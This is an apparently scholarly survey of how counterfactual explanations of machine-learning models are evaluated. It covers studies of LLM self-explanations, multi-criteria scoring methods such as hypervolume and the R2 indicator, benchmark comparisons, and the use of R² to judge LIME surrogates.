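| Overlapping clusters (synthetic) | −2% (n.s.) | 41% | 56% | 34% |
| Adult (census) | 0% (n.s.) | 4% (n.s.) | 99% | 70% |
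| California housing | 11% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10% | −18% | 100% | 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 66% | 100% | 97% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | −35% | 100% | 100% |

Realism and proximity both improved significantly on five of the nine datasets, and validity stayed the same or rose on four of those five. The conflict between realism and proximity therefore depends partly on the model. Realism didn't improve on the overlapping clusters, which makes sense because counterfactuals at the boundary between them are already among real data.

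In a linear model, the required changes can shrink because the weights on the features shift. If only debt can change, the required change is the gap in the score divided by the weight on debt. A model that relies less on age and more on debt can therefore approve an applicant after a smaller change in debt. *Counterfactual Training* proves that, under certain assumptions, its method makes a linear model relatively less sensitive to a fixed feature.

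The largest fall in cost, on Give Me Some Credit, doesn't fit this explanation, because the network's sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on the paper's measure. Give Me Some Credit was also the only dataset on which accuracy on ordinary test data fell substantially. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped especially fast under adversarial attack, so the paper suggests that it had depended on meaningless associations. That may be right, but a lender would want to confirm this before giving up accurate predictions for advice that requires smaller changes.

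Average validity fell from 89% to 83% with some features fixed, and from 94% to 91% with all features free to change. *Counterfactual Training* says this is expected because the method deliberately removes some of the counterfactuals that an ordinary model would accept. It argues that the fall is not a defect because longer searches can raise validity, the counterfactuals the search finds still generally require smaller changes, and a valid counterfactual may require too large a change to be useful.

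The first reason is plausible, since validity depends on the search budget. The second is weaker, because the cost figures cover only valid counterfactuals. On the overlapping clusters, cost fell by 41% while validity fell from 56% to 34%, so some of the reduction may come from hard cases dropping out of the average. The third is true but doesn't help an applicant who gets no explanation.

The paper also says that more realistic counterfactuals are "inevitably more costly", meaning farther from the original input. This seems to contradict its table, but the two are compatible if the claim is about a fixed model. Changing the model can bring realistic counterfactuals closer, but it can also remove unrealistic ones that were nearby. The paper suggests this is why distances rose on the digits, where small changes to the input were enough for an adversarial attack on the ordinary network.

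Only someone who controls the model can use this approach. An auditor has to explain the model that made the decision, and retraining would create a different model.

### Language models explaining their own decisions

A large language model can write a counterfactual for its own prediction when prompted, without gradients or optimisation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) studies these self-generated counterfactuals. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) cite that paper among earlier work that found such counterfactuals typically valid but did not examine whether the changes were as small as possible.

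Measuring this is hard for free text, because nobody can check every possible edit. Mayne and colleagues avoided the problem by building three small datasets that contained every permitted combination of a few features:

- The income task had 1,920 combinations of age and education, and the model predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.
- The house-price task had 1,600 combinations of floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model predicted whether the price exceeded $1.5 million.
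- The heart-disease task had 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the model predicted whether the patient had the disease.

They described each case in words and recorded the model's prediction for every one, which gave them its entire decision boundary. They could then find the nearest valid counterfactual $x^*$ for any input $x$ and compare it with the counterfactual $x'$ that the model wrote:

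$$\text{excess distance}=d_G(x,x')-d_G(x,x^*)$$

Here $d_G$ is Gower distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. An excess distance of 0.36 means the edit was larger than the smallest sufficient change by 36% of the largest possible distance in the dataset.

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. They used one prompt that simply requested a change that would flip the prediction, and another that requested the smallest such change and explained how to compute the distance. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

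| Task | Simple prompt: validity | Simple prompt: excess distance | Minimal prompt: validity | Minimal prompt: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

With the simple prompt, the models often made very large changes. When o3 had to revise a house so that its own predicted price would be above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such an answer is valid but gives almost no information about where the boundary lies. It probably isn't very realistic either, so the only benefit of the extra distance here is a safety margin.

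With the minimal prompt, most edits were too small to flip the prediction. The highest validity was 67%, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on income, and o3's validity ranged from 32% to 50% across the tasks. The small excess distances in the last column make the models look somewhat better than they are, because the column covers only valid counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues note that small edits succeed mainly when the original input is already close to the boundary. Across all models and tasks, only 15% of answers to the minimal prompt were a nearest valid counterfactual, compared with 3% for the simple prompt.

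Unlike the trade-off between realism and distance, this one arises only because the models don't locate their own boundaries accurately, which makes a large edit safer than a small one. Each input in these datasets has a counterfactual that is both valid and minimal, and a program could find it every time by searching fewer than 2,000 recorded predictions. If the models' edits were targeted just past the boundary and missed equally often in both directions, about half would be valid. The average validity of 20% to 36% suggests that the edits were also systematically too small.

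Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simpler causes. The two DeepSeek models and o3 chose the closest of four houses correctly in at least 98% of trials, so these models could compute the distance. When Llama 3.3 70B received 50 rewordings of the income question, 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under all of them, so an unstable boundary was not the main problem. Its validity under the minimal prompt was also only 12% to 13% with three other distance formulas. (The table of these results is labelled as house prices, but its figures for Gower distance match the income task, so it is unclear which data the check used.)

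The most likely cause is that the models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek model and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer to the revised question. The model often referred instead to the boundary of some external model. When they told it to predict its answers for at least five candidates, validity rose only from 21% to 23%, and excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. They point out that standard training does not reward a model for predicting its own behaviour in a separate conversation. All seven models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

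In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report much higher validity for minimal edits to text. They tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative and on deciding whether a passage implied a given statement. In their basic prompt, they asked for minimal changes that would flip the prediction.

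Larger models had much higher flip rates. On film reviews, the rate rose from 3% for the smallest LLaMA model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. On the second task, it rose from 22% to 87% for LLaMA and from 53% to 94% for Qwen. Across all settings, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues, however, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results.

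The two studies measure edit size differently, which probably explains much of the gap in validity. Kalyvas and colleagues measure closeness as 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. By this measure, replacing "dull" with "superb" is a tiny edit, but it may move a review far past the decision boundary. In a table of numbers, such an overshoot would show up as excess distance. Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that a high closeness score doesn't mean the edit was the smallest possible.

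They also tried a guided prompt, which first asked the model to list the words responsible for its prediction and then allowed it to change only those words. The results for the larger models on film reviews were:

| Model | Flip rate, basic | Flip rate, guided | Closeness, basic | Closeness, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 74% | 0.805 | 0.816 |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 82% | 0.742 | 0.897 |
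| Qwen 72B | 94% | 83% | 0.780 | 0.887 |
| LLaMA 8B | 80% | 94% | 0.700 | 0.864 |
| LLaMA 70B | 82% | 89% | 0.883 | 0.916 |

With the guided prompt, the three Qwen models made smaller edits but had lower validity on both tasks, though the differences were mostly smaller on the second. The two LLaMA models improved on both measures for film reviews. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that guidance lowers the flip rate, but in their own results the guided prompt had a higher flip rate than the basic one in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task, so asking for smaller edits doesn't always reduce validity. When it does, the basic prompt scores better on flip rate and the guided prompt scores better on closeness.

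## Combining the scores and comparing methods

An applicant who will read only one explanation needs someone to choose between B, C and D, and a researcher who wants to name the best of several methods has the same problem on a larger scale. All three candidates are on the Pareto front when the criteria are L2 distance from the applicant and L1 distance to the nearest approved customer. Choosing between them therefore requires a rule for trading one criterion against the other. Lower is better in both columns:

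| Candidate | L2 from the applicant | Distance to the nearest approved customer |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1.41 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 |
| D | 3.04 | 0 |

### Weighted sums

The most common rule is to add the scores after giving each a weight, as Wachter and colleagues do with the two terms of their objective. If $w$ is the weight on distance from the applicant, the total is

$$S(x')=w\,d(x,x')+(1-w)\,d_{\text{near}}(x')$$

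and the lowest total wins. With equal weights, D wins with 1.52, against 1.75 for C and 1.96 for B. D also wins with any weight on distance below 0.59, and B wins with any weight above 0.63. C wins only in the narrow gap between them, so someone who sets the weight in advance, without seeing the candidates, will probably never be shown C.

If C were 1.7 from the nearest approved customer instead of 1.5, no weight would select it, even though neither B nor D would beat it on both criteria. A weighted sum misses any candidate that lies in a dent in the Pareto front. The effect of a weight also depends on the units, because measuring a criterion in thousands of euros instead of tens of thousands has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten.

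### Nearness to an ideal point

Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, look at the candidates first and then pick a compromise. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run nine existing methods on the same input and pool the results.
2. Discard counterfactuals that don't flip the prediction or that change a forbidden feature.
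3. Keep only the Pareto front.
4. Build an ideal point from the best value on the front for each criterion. Usually no candidate has all of these values.
5. Rescale each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and return the candidate nearest to the ideal point.

In the loan example, the ideal point combines B's distance of 1.41 with D's perfect realism. After rescaling, the ideal is at (0, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (0.36, 0.6) and D at (1, 0). The straight-line distances from the ideal are 1 for B, 0.70 for C and 1 for D, so the applicant receives C. If the two coordinates are added instead, C still wins, but by a much smaller margin, 0.96 against 1.

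C's win depends on B, even though B isn't selected. If none of the nine methods had returned B, C and D would each be best on one criterion and worst on the other, and they would tie. Any two-criterion front with only two candidates ends in a tie, because rescaling puts them at opposite corners. Stępka and colleagues count it as an advantage that users don't have to supply weights, because few people could say how much realism is worth in units of distance. But treating the rescaled criteria as equally important is also a choice of weights, and those weights change whenever the range of the candidates' scores does.

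Stępka and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a 24-year-old from a census dataset. The nine methods returned 82 counterfactuals. Five were invalid, and 18 others changed the person's race, sex or native country. Of the 59 that remained, 13 were on the Pareto front, and the one nearest to the ideal point changed only the person's capital gain, from 0 to 17,327. The criteria were proximity, average distance to the nearest real examples, and "discriminative power", which is the share of those neighbours that the model puts in the same class as the counterfactual. (The paper gives the winner 0.962 on the second and 0.11 on the third. These are probably the wrong way round, since the best available values were 0.11 and 1.)

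### Dividing validity by distance

A ratio also avoids explicit weights. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, define the Counterfactual Evaluation Score as validity divided by average distance:

$$\mathcal{C}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x'_i)\neq f(x_i)\bigr]}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}d(x_i,x'_i)}$$

A higher score is better. Ge and colleagues designed the score for feature attributions, which are explanations that name the features responsible for a prediction. For the sentence "This is delightful", which a model classifies as positive, an attribution might name the word "delightful". A program then replaces only the named words and checks whether the prediction flips. If small replacements are enough, the attribution probably named words that mattered. Ge and colleagues tested the score on logistic regression, a model simple enough that the features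 behind its predictions are known. They report that the score correlated with this ground truth as well as or better than established measures did.

That evidence concerns attributions, and the score works much less well for comparing methods that generate counterfactuals. It has no term for realism, so a tiny adversarial change that flips the prediction gets an excellent score. It also lets a short distance make up for failure, since halving the average distance raises the score as much as doubling the validity. In Khorram and Li's results on handwritten digits, dividing validity by mean L1 distance gives about 14 for their own method, which almost always reached the target class, and about 29 for the Contrastive Explanation Method, which failed on more than half of the images.

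The score can also depend on the order of the search. For features with a limited set of values, the algorithm that Ge and colleagues print returns the first combination that flips the prediction, which may not be the nearest. If no combination works, it picks one at random. The random pick adds its distance to the denominator, so it can change the final score, although they write that it has no effect because it adds nothing to the numerator.

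### Hypervolume

Some methods return a set of counterfactuals and leave the choice to the user. Multi-Objective Counterfactuals, for example, uses an evolutionary algorithm to look for trade-offs between the gap to the target prediction, Gower distance, the number of changed features and distance to real data. Its developers compare such sets by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set beats.

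The calculation starts from a reference point $(r_1,r_2)$ that is worse than any acceptable candidate. With two criteria, sort the $n$ candidates on the front by their first score, write $(a_i,b_i)$ for the scores of the $i$-th, and set $b_0=r_2$. The hypervolume is then an area:

$$HV=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_1-a_i)(b_{i-1}-b_i)$$

For the loan candidates and the reference point (4, 3), the three terms are:

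- B: (4 − 1.41) × (3 − 2.5) = 1.29
- C: (4 − 2) × (2.5 − 1.5) = 2.00
- D: (4 − 3.04) × (1.5 − 0) = 1.44

The total is about 4.73, while C alone would get (4 − 2) × (3 − 1.5) = 3.0. Higher is better, so the set beats the single candidate. Adding a candidate that no other beats always raises the hypervolume, provided it beats the reference point. Changing the units of a criterion multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

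An evaluator could make either C or D win by moving the reference point, without changing the explanations. With the reference point at (4, 3), C scores 3.0 and D scores 2.88 when each is scored alone. Moving it to (5, 3) raises C to 4.5 and D to 5.88, so D wins. Moving it to (3, 3) reduces D's score to zero, because D's distance of 3.04 exceeds the new limit of 3.

Hypervolume also favours methods that return many candidates. This makes sense if the user will study the whole set, but Multi-Objective Counterfactuals found 82 valid counterfactuals for one loan applicant, and few people would read them all. Stępka and colleagues cite research on choice overload as a reason to return only one.

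### The R2 indicator

The R2 indicator scores a set of solutions by how well it would serve people with different preferences. It is unrelated to R², the coefficient of determination. It comes from multi-objective optimisation, where Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2024), in *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator Achieving Pareto Compliance by Integration*, describe it as one of the most commonly used scores for sets. They do not use it to score counterfactuals, and neither do Stępka and colleagues or Furman and colleagues, so it should not be considered a standard measure in this field.

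Each imagined person has a pair of weights, $w_1$ for the first criterion and $w_2$ for the second, which add up to 1. The person judges a candidate by its worse weighted gap from an ideal point $(z_1,z_2)$ and picks the candidate for which this gap is smallest. The indicator is the average over a set of weights $W$:

$$R2=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w\in W}\;\min_{i}\;\max\bigl(w_1(a_i-z_1),\;w_2(b_i-z_2)\bigr)$$

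Lower is better. Here is the calculation for three people and an ideal point of (0, 0):

| Weights (distance, realism) | B | C | D | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.41 | 2 | 3.04 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1 | 1.52 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.72 | 1.5 | 1.52 | 0.80 |

The set scores about 0.80, compared with 1.5 for C alone, because each person can choose a favourite from the set instead of having to accept C.

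The R2 indicator requires a best possible point, while hypervolume requires a worst acceptable one. Schäpermeier and Kerschke argue that the best point is often easier to find. For distances, it is zero. But the result depends on units, and the usual version, which uses a short list of weights, can give the same score after a useful candidate is added. Suppose a method also returned an income of 5.5 with a debt of 2. The lender would approve this candidate. Its L2 distance is 2.5 and its distance to the nearest approved customer is 1, so none of the other three beats it. Adding it raises the hypervolume from 4.73 to 5.00, but the R2 indicator stays at 0.80 because none of the three people prefers the new candidate.

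Schäpermeier and Kerschke solve this problem by replacing the sum with an integral, which averages over every possible weight. They prove that any candidate that improves the set then improves the score. In the loan example, the exact score is 0.88 for the set and 1.32 for C alone, and the extra candidate lowers the set's score to 0.87. D was ahead of B with three weights, but B is very slightly ahead with all of them (1.51 against 1.52). Their exact formula covers only two criteria, though, and most evaluations of counterfactuals use more. If the list of weights is fixed, a longer list helps, and about 1,000 weights gave a good approximation on their test problem.

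### Average ranks

Hypervolume and the R2 indicator compare sets of counterfactuals for one input. To compare methods across many inputs, benchmarks often replace scores with ranks. If $r_i^j$ is the rank of method $j$ on input $i$, with 1 for the best, the average over $Q$ inputs is

$$\bar R_j=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}r_i^j$$

Ranks don't depend on units, and one extreme value can't dominate them. This helped Mazzine and Martens (2021) in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*. On their numerical datasets, even the best-ranked methods had average distances in the hundreds of thousands when scaled by the median absolute deviation, presumably because some features hardly vary.

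Ranking can also handle missing counterfactuals, by placing a method last on every input for which it fails. Suppose one method explains 10 of 100 applications at a distance of 1, and another explains all 100 at a distance of 2. The first has the better average distance, but it ranks first on only 10 applications and second on the other 90, so its average rank is 1.9, against 1.1 for the second. The average distance shows that the first method finds closer counterfactuals when it works, while the average rank favours the second, which is the better one to rely on for a new applicant. Ranking discards the size of each difference, so a method that wins by a cent counts the same as one that wins by €10,000.

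Mazzine and Martens test whether the ranks differ by more than chance. A Friedman test checks for any difference among the methods, and if it finds one, a Nemenyi test compares them in pairs. For $k$ methods and $N$ independent cases, two average ranks differ significantly if the gap is at least

$$CD=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $q$ is about 3.16 for ten methods at the 5% level. They compared ten algorithms on 3,925 inputs from 22 datasets. If every input counts as an independent case, a gap of 0.22 ranks is significant. If every dataset counts as one case, the gap has to be 2.9. Inputs from one dataset share a model and a set of features, so they aren't fully independent, and a difference that passes the first test but not the second may not hold on a new dataset.

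Stępka and colleagues average ranks over seven measures instead of over inputs, and three versions of their ensemble take the top places on all four of their datasets. Some of that success follows from the design, because the ensemble uses three of the seven measures to select counterfactuals, its filter guarantees a fourth (actionability), and pooling nine methods nearly guarantees a fifth (coverage).

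The printed ranks also don't follow from the printed scores. On German credit data, Growing Spheres has the second-worst average on four of the seven measures, yet its average rank is printed as 2.71, the best of the nine single methods. Ranking the printed averages, with ties sharing the better place, gives it 7.9. The ensemble still comes first on this dataset, with 3.1 to 3.3 for its three versions and 5.0 for the next method. The conclusion may well hold, but the printed ranks need checking.

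### Benchmarks on tabular data

The papers that introduced these algorithms each tested them on one to four datasets. Mazzine and Martens's 2021 benchmark used 22, of which eight had only categorical features, nine had only numerical features and five had both. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer on each dataset, drew up to 100 test cases per class, and gave every algorithm the same networks and cases.

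An algorithm called CADEX flipped the most predictions, 3,549 of 3,925. Growing Spheres made the smallest changes, with a mean L2 distance of 0.75. CADEX ranked second on distance, with 4.3. Mazzine and Martens then counted only counterfactuals that obeyed basic rules: numbers had to stay within the range of the data, each person had to belong to exactly one category, and features linked by a formula, such as the radius and area of a cell, had to agree. The number of successes fell by 27% for CADEX, to 2,576, and by 77% for Growing Spheres.

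With the rules applied, CADEX had the best average rank for L2 distance because it succeeded on more inputs, although its mean distance of 4.54 was three times that of the runner-up. The rules set a low bar for realism, but they still changed which algorithm ranked first. The winner also varied with the type of data. On purely numerical datasets, an algorithm called SEDC had the highest success rate under the rules, at 61%. Mazzine and Martens concluded that no algorithm was best overall.

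CARLA, a Python library also from 2021, combines several methods, datasets and measures. Furman and colleagues describe it as one of the earliest and most widely adopted benchmarking libraries, but point out that it doesn't standardize the models, the preprocessing or the rules about which features may change. Two papers that use CARLA can therefore still run different experiments.

CEL, which Furman and colleagues published in July 2026, does fix them. Thirteen of its 18 datasets are for classification and five for regression. The benchmark divides each dataset into five parts, holds out each part in turn for testing, and trains two types of model per task, one linear and one a neural network. The main results compare methods within groups. For methods that explain individual classifications, they were:

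- PPCEF and CCHVAE, which both use generative models of the data, had near-perfect validity and high likelihood.
- CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals, but with lower likelihood and only moderate validity on mixed data.
- DiCE changed the fewest features, also with lower likelihood.
- SACE, which builds on real cases, made much larger changes.
- CEGP also changed few features, but averaged 474 seconds of computing time, against 12 for CCHVAE.

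Other methods in CEL look for one change that works for a whole population or group. AReS, which looks for a single rule for everyone, made smaller changes when it succeeded than the two methods it was compared with, but its validity on census data was only 17%. Among methods for subgroups, T-CREx gave closer and more realistic counterfactuals than GLANCE but seldom succeeded. In both cases, the method with the shorter distances succeeded on fewer inputs, so the comparison may reflect which inputs each method could handle.

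Furman and colleagues also conclude that no method is best on every measure, except in regression, where they write that the method of Wachter and colleagues "dominates across all metrics". But they compared only two methods for regression, and they describe the two as comparable in accuracy and sparsity. The Wachter method's clear advantages were in likelihood and speed.

### Averages that hide target classes

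CEL restricts each dataset with several classes to a chosen pair, and Mazzine and Martens merged all classes except the largest into one. Both choices make methods easier to compare, but they remove the choice of which class the counterfactual should reach. *Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods by requesting counterfactuals in every possible target class, using 100 images and nine neural networks. Six of the networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and three classified small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table compares the share of all requests that succeeded with the share of images for which at least one target worked. Requests that ran out of time count as failures.

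| Method | Digits: all requests | Digits: at least one target | Photographs: all requests | Photographs: at least one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| PIECE | 27% | 79% | 75% | 99% |
| alibi-CF | 61% | 77% | 92% | 100% |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 67% | 100% | 66% | 100% |

If any new class counted as a success, four methods would score 100% on the photographs, even though one of them, alibi-Proto-CF, failed to produce the requested class a third of the time. Using a single fixed target would also be misleading, because the score would depend on which pair of classes the evaluator chose. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Excluding attempts that ran out of time raises these rates to 78% and 17%, so the time limit explains some of the failures but not the gap between the pairs.

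For realism, Kareem and colleagues add a measure from geography, Moran's index, which shows whether neighbouring pixels have similar values:

$$I=\frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $\bar x$ is the mean, $w_{ij}$ is 1 if pixels $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all the $w_{ij}$. A value near 1 means large smooth patches, and a value near 0 means noise. A perfect checkerboard would score about 0 under the rule that Kareem and colleagues use, which counts the eight surrounding pixels as neighbours, because four match the centre and four don't. The paper describes the score as −1.

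The index is useful for catching visual artifacts. In one example, an image of a 7 scored 0.723 and three attempts to turn it into a 3 scored between 0.685 and 0.728, while a fourth, with a checkerboard pattern in one corner, scored 0.451. But the formula doesn't use the target class or any real images, so a smooth blob would score well, as would the original 7 if a method returned it unchanged. Kareem and colleagues propose using the index to filter out some bad images, alongside other measures of realism.

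Those other measures barely agreed with one another. The rank correlation between IM1, which compares the errors of two autoencoders, and average similarity to real images of the target class was 0.01 on the digits and −0.07 on the photographs. Agreement would have produced a strongly negative correlation, because low IM1 and high similarity are both good. Moran's index agreed slightly better with the same similarity score, at 0.26 and 0.17. On both datasets, alibi-Proto-CF had the best average IM1 and the worst Moran's index. It is a version of the method for which Van Looveren and Klaise devised IM1, and its search includes an autoencoder, so its better IM1 is weak evidence that its images look more real.

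### One method, opposite results

Growing Spheres made the smallest changes in one benchmark and some of the largest in another. In Mazzine and Martens's benchmark, its mean distance on the mixed datasets, which include German credit and census data, was less than a third of the runner-up's. In Stępka and colleagues' benchmark, which also used those two datasets, its average distance was over five times that of CADEX on the credit data and 14 times on the census data.

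The two studies used different distance formulas, software and neural networks, and any of these could contribute. Impossible category values, such as being 40% a homeowner, are probably another cause. A search that allows them will often find a closer counterfactual than one that has to choose between renting and owning. When Mazzine and Martens ruled out such values, most of the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres disappeared. A method's name therefore doesn't identify a fixed procedure, because its results also depend on how a particular program encodes the data.

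Kareem and colleagues had software problems too. Some of their methods needed one programming framework and some another, so they trained most of the networks twice. For the photographs, the accuracy of supposedly identical networks differed by up to 5.3 percentage points, so the methods were not explaining quite the same models. For one digit network they converted the weights instead, and alibi-CF then failed on almost every request. If its success rate there was close to zero, its average over the other five digit networks was about 73%, compared with the 61% over all six in the table. C-Min-Edit led the table with 69%, so converting that one network may have decided which method came first. Kareem and colleagues also mention bugs in the original code as a cause of incorrect counterfactuals.

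The names of the measures can also mislead, because researchers use the same name for different things. Mazzine and Martens define "sparsity" as the share of features left unchanged, Furman and colleagues as the share changed, and Stępka and colleagues as the number changed. A high value is good under the first definition and bad under the other two.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, August 2026) describes the evaluation of counterfactuals as ambiguous for a further reason: apart from checking validity, researchers have no clear guidelines on which measure to use. Methods are built to do well on particular measures, and the papers introducing them generally report better results than earlier methods on a selection of measures. Two very similar methods can also give the same person quite different advice.

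Stefanowski, who co-developed the ideal-point procedure, recommends using a wider range of measures and borrowing from multi-criteria decision analysis. More measures would make weaknesses harder to hide, but they would also make candidates harder to eliminate, because each measure gives a candidate another chance to avoid elimination, as L2 distance does for B.

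## What R² measures when it is used to judge explanations

R² (not the R2 indicator) can measure how well someone who has read an explanation could predict what the model does with other inputs, because it compares a set of predictions with the numbers they were supposed to match. Scores for validity, distance and realism don't measure this.

### The formula and a worked example

Let $f_1,\dots,f_n$ be a model's outputs for $n$ inputs, and let $g_1,\dots,g_n$ be predictions of those outputs. The sum of squared errors means little alone, because it grows with the number of inputs and depends on the units. A useful baseline is the error of someone who can't tell the inputs apart and has to predict the same number $c$ for all of them. That error, $\sum_i(f_i-c)^2$, is smallest when its derivative, $-2\sum_i(f_i-c)$, is zero, which makes $c$ the mean output $\bar f$. R² is one minus the ratio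 of the two errors:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(f_i-g_i)^2}{\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2}$$

Perfect predictions score 1 and predicting the mean every time scores 0. Anything worse than that is negative, with no lower limit.

Suppose the model outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the baseline error is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20. Three sets of predictions then score as follows:

| Predictions | Squared error | R² | Squared Pearson correlation |
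|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.80 | −3 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation, $r$, measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope and height. The predictions in the top row are always 0.2 plus half the output, and those in the bottom row are always 1 minus the output. Both rows follow a line exactly, so the squared correlation is 1 for each, even though the top row's predictions cover only half the true range and the bottom row's predictions fall as the output rises.

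The exact relation between the two measures is

$$R^2=r^2-\Bigl(r-\frac{s_g}{s_f}\Bigr)^2-\Bigl(\frac{\bar g-\bar f}{s_f}\Bigr)^2$$

where $s_f$ and $s_g$ are the standard deviations of the outputs and the predictions. The second term penalises a wrong scale or sign, and the third penalises predictions that are too high or too low on average. For the top row this gives 1 − 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.7, and for the bottom row 1 − 4 − 0 = −3. R² can therefore never exceed the squared correlation. The two are equal when the predictions come from an ordinary least-squares line and the evaluator scores it on the data used to fit it, which is probably why people often treat them as the same thing.

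### R² for a surrogate model

R² is a common score for surrogate models, which imitate a complex model in a simpler form. The best-known method for building one around a single input is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). As *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, a paper on evaluating such surrogates, describes it, LIME works like this:

1. Make many altered copies of the input by adding random noise to its features.
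2. Run the complex model $f$ on every copy.
3. Give each copy $z$ a weight $\pi_x(z)=e^{-d(x,z)^2/\gamma^2}$, so that copies far from the input $x$ count for little. The width $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ that makes the weighted squared error $\sum_z\pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$ small, with a penalty on large coefficients.

The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. The matching R² uses the same weights in both sums, with $\bar f_\pi$ as the weighted mean output:

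$$R^2_\pi=1-\frac{\sum_z\pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2}{\sum_z\pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-\bar f_\pi)^2}$$

Some software reports an R² with every explanation. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, the manual for a version of LIME in the programming language R, Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty call it the "quality of the model used for the explanation". Their program makes 5,000 altered copies by default for tabular data.

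"Quality" is too generous a word, as the loan example shows. The lender's output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and it depends only on income minus debt. Suppose the weighted copies follow a bell curve around the applicant in both features. Ignoring the penalty, the best linear surrogate then gives income and debt equal and opposite coefficients, which is exactly how the lender treats them. Its R² is

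$$R^2=\frac{\varphi(t)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where $t$ is the applicant's distance from the threshold, in standard deviations of the copies' scores, $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $p$ is the share of copies that the lender would approve.

| Distance to the threshold | Copies approved | R² | Typical error of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
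| 2 | 2.3% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The surrogate's errors get smaller further from the threshold, but its R² gets worse. The lender refuses nearly every copy there, so the model is almost flat and predicting the mean is very accurate. R² measures only the improvement on that baseline. If the lender refused every copy, R² would be undefined because its denominator would be zero. A low R² may therefore mean only that small changes make little difference to the lender's decision, so it helps to report the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) as well.

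A low R² can still be a useful warning to someone who wants a counterfactual. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* proposes a score called prescriptivity, which treats the surrogate as advice. It finds the nearest point $x'$ at which the surrogate predicts 0.5, and checks how close the real model's output is to 0.5 there:

$$\text{prescriptivity}=\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\frac{|f(x')-0.5|}{0.5}\Bigr)$$

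This assumes a model with graded outputs, because a lender's plain yes or no is never near 0.5. In the loan example, the applicant is 2 below the threshold. If the copies' scores have a standard deviation of 2, the surrogate's advice is an income of 4.4 and a debt of 0.6. The lender would approve this, although the smaller change in candidate B is also enough. If the standard deviation is 1, the advice is an income of 7.4 and a debt of −2.4, which is impossible. The coefficients point in the right direction in both cases, but in the second they are far too small to locate the boundary.

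An explanation can also fit the model poorly and still be useful as advice. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* compares LIME with SHAP, a method that uses ideas from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. Both explained the same prediction of whether a person often consumed caffeine. The paper measures fit around the input with the F1 score, which measures agreement between yes-or-no predictions, rather than with R². LIME scored 0.762 and SHAP 0.375, yet changing the top four features according to SHAP's explanation brought the model's output closer to the boundary. The paper warns that this kind of fit favours LIME, which optimises for it, and that the result depends heavily on how the program samples the copies.

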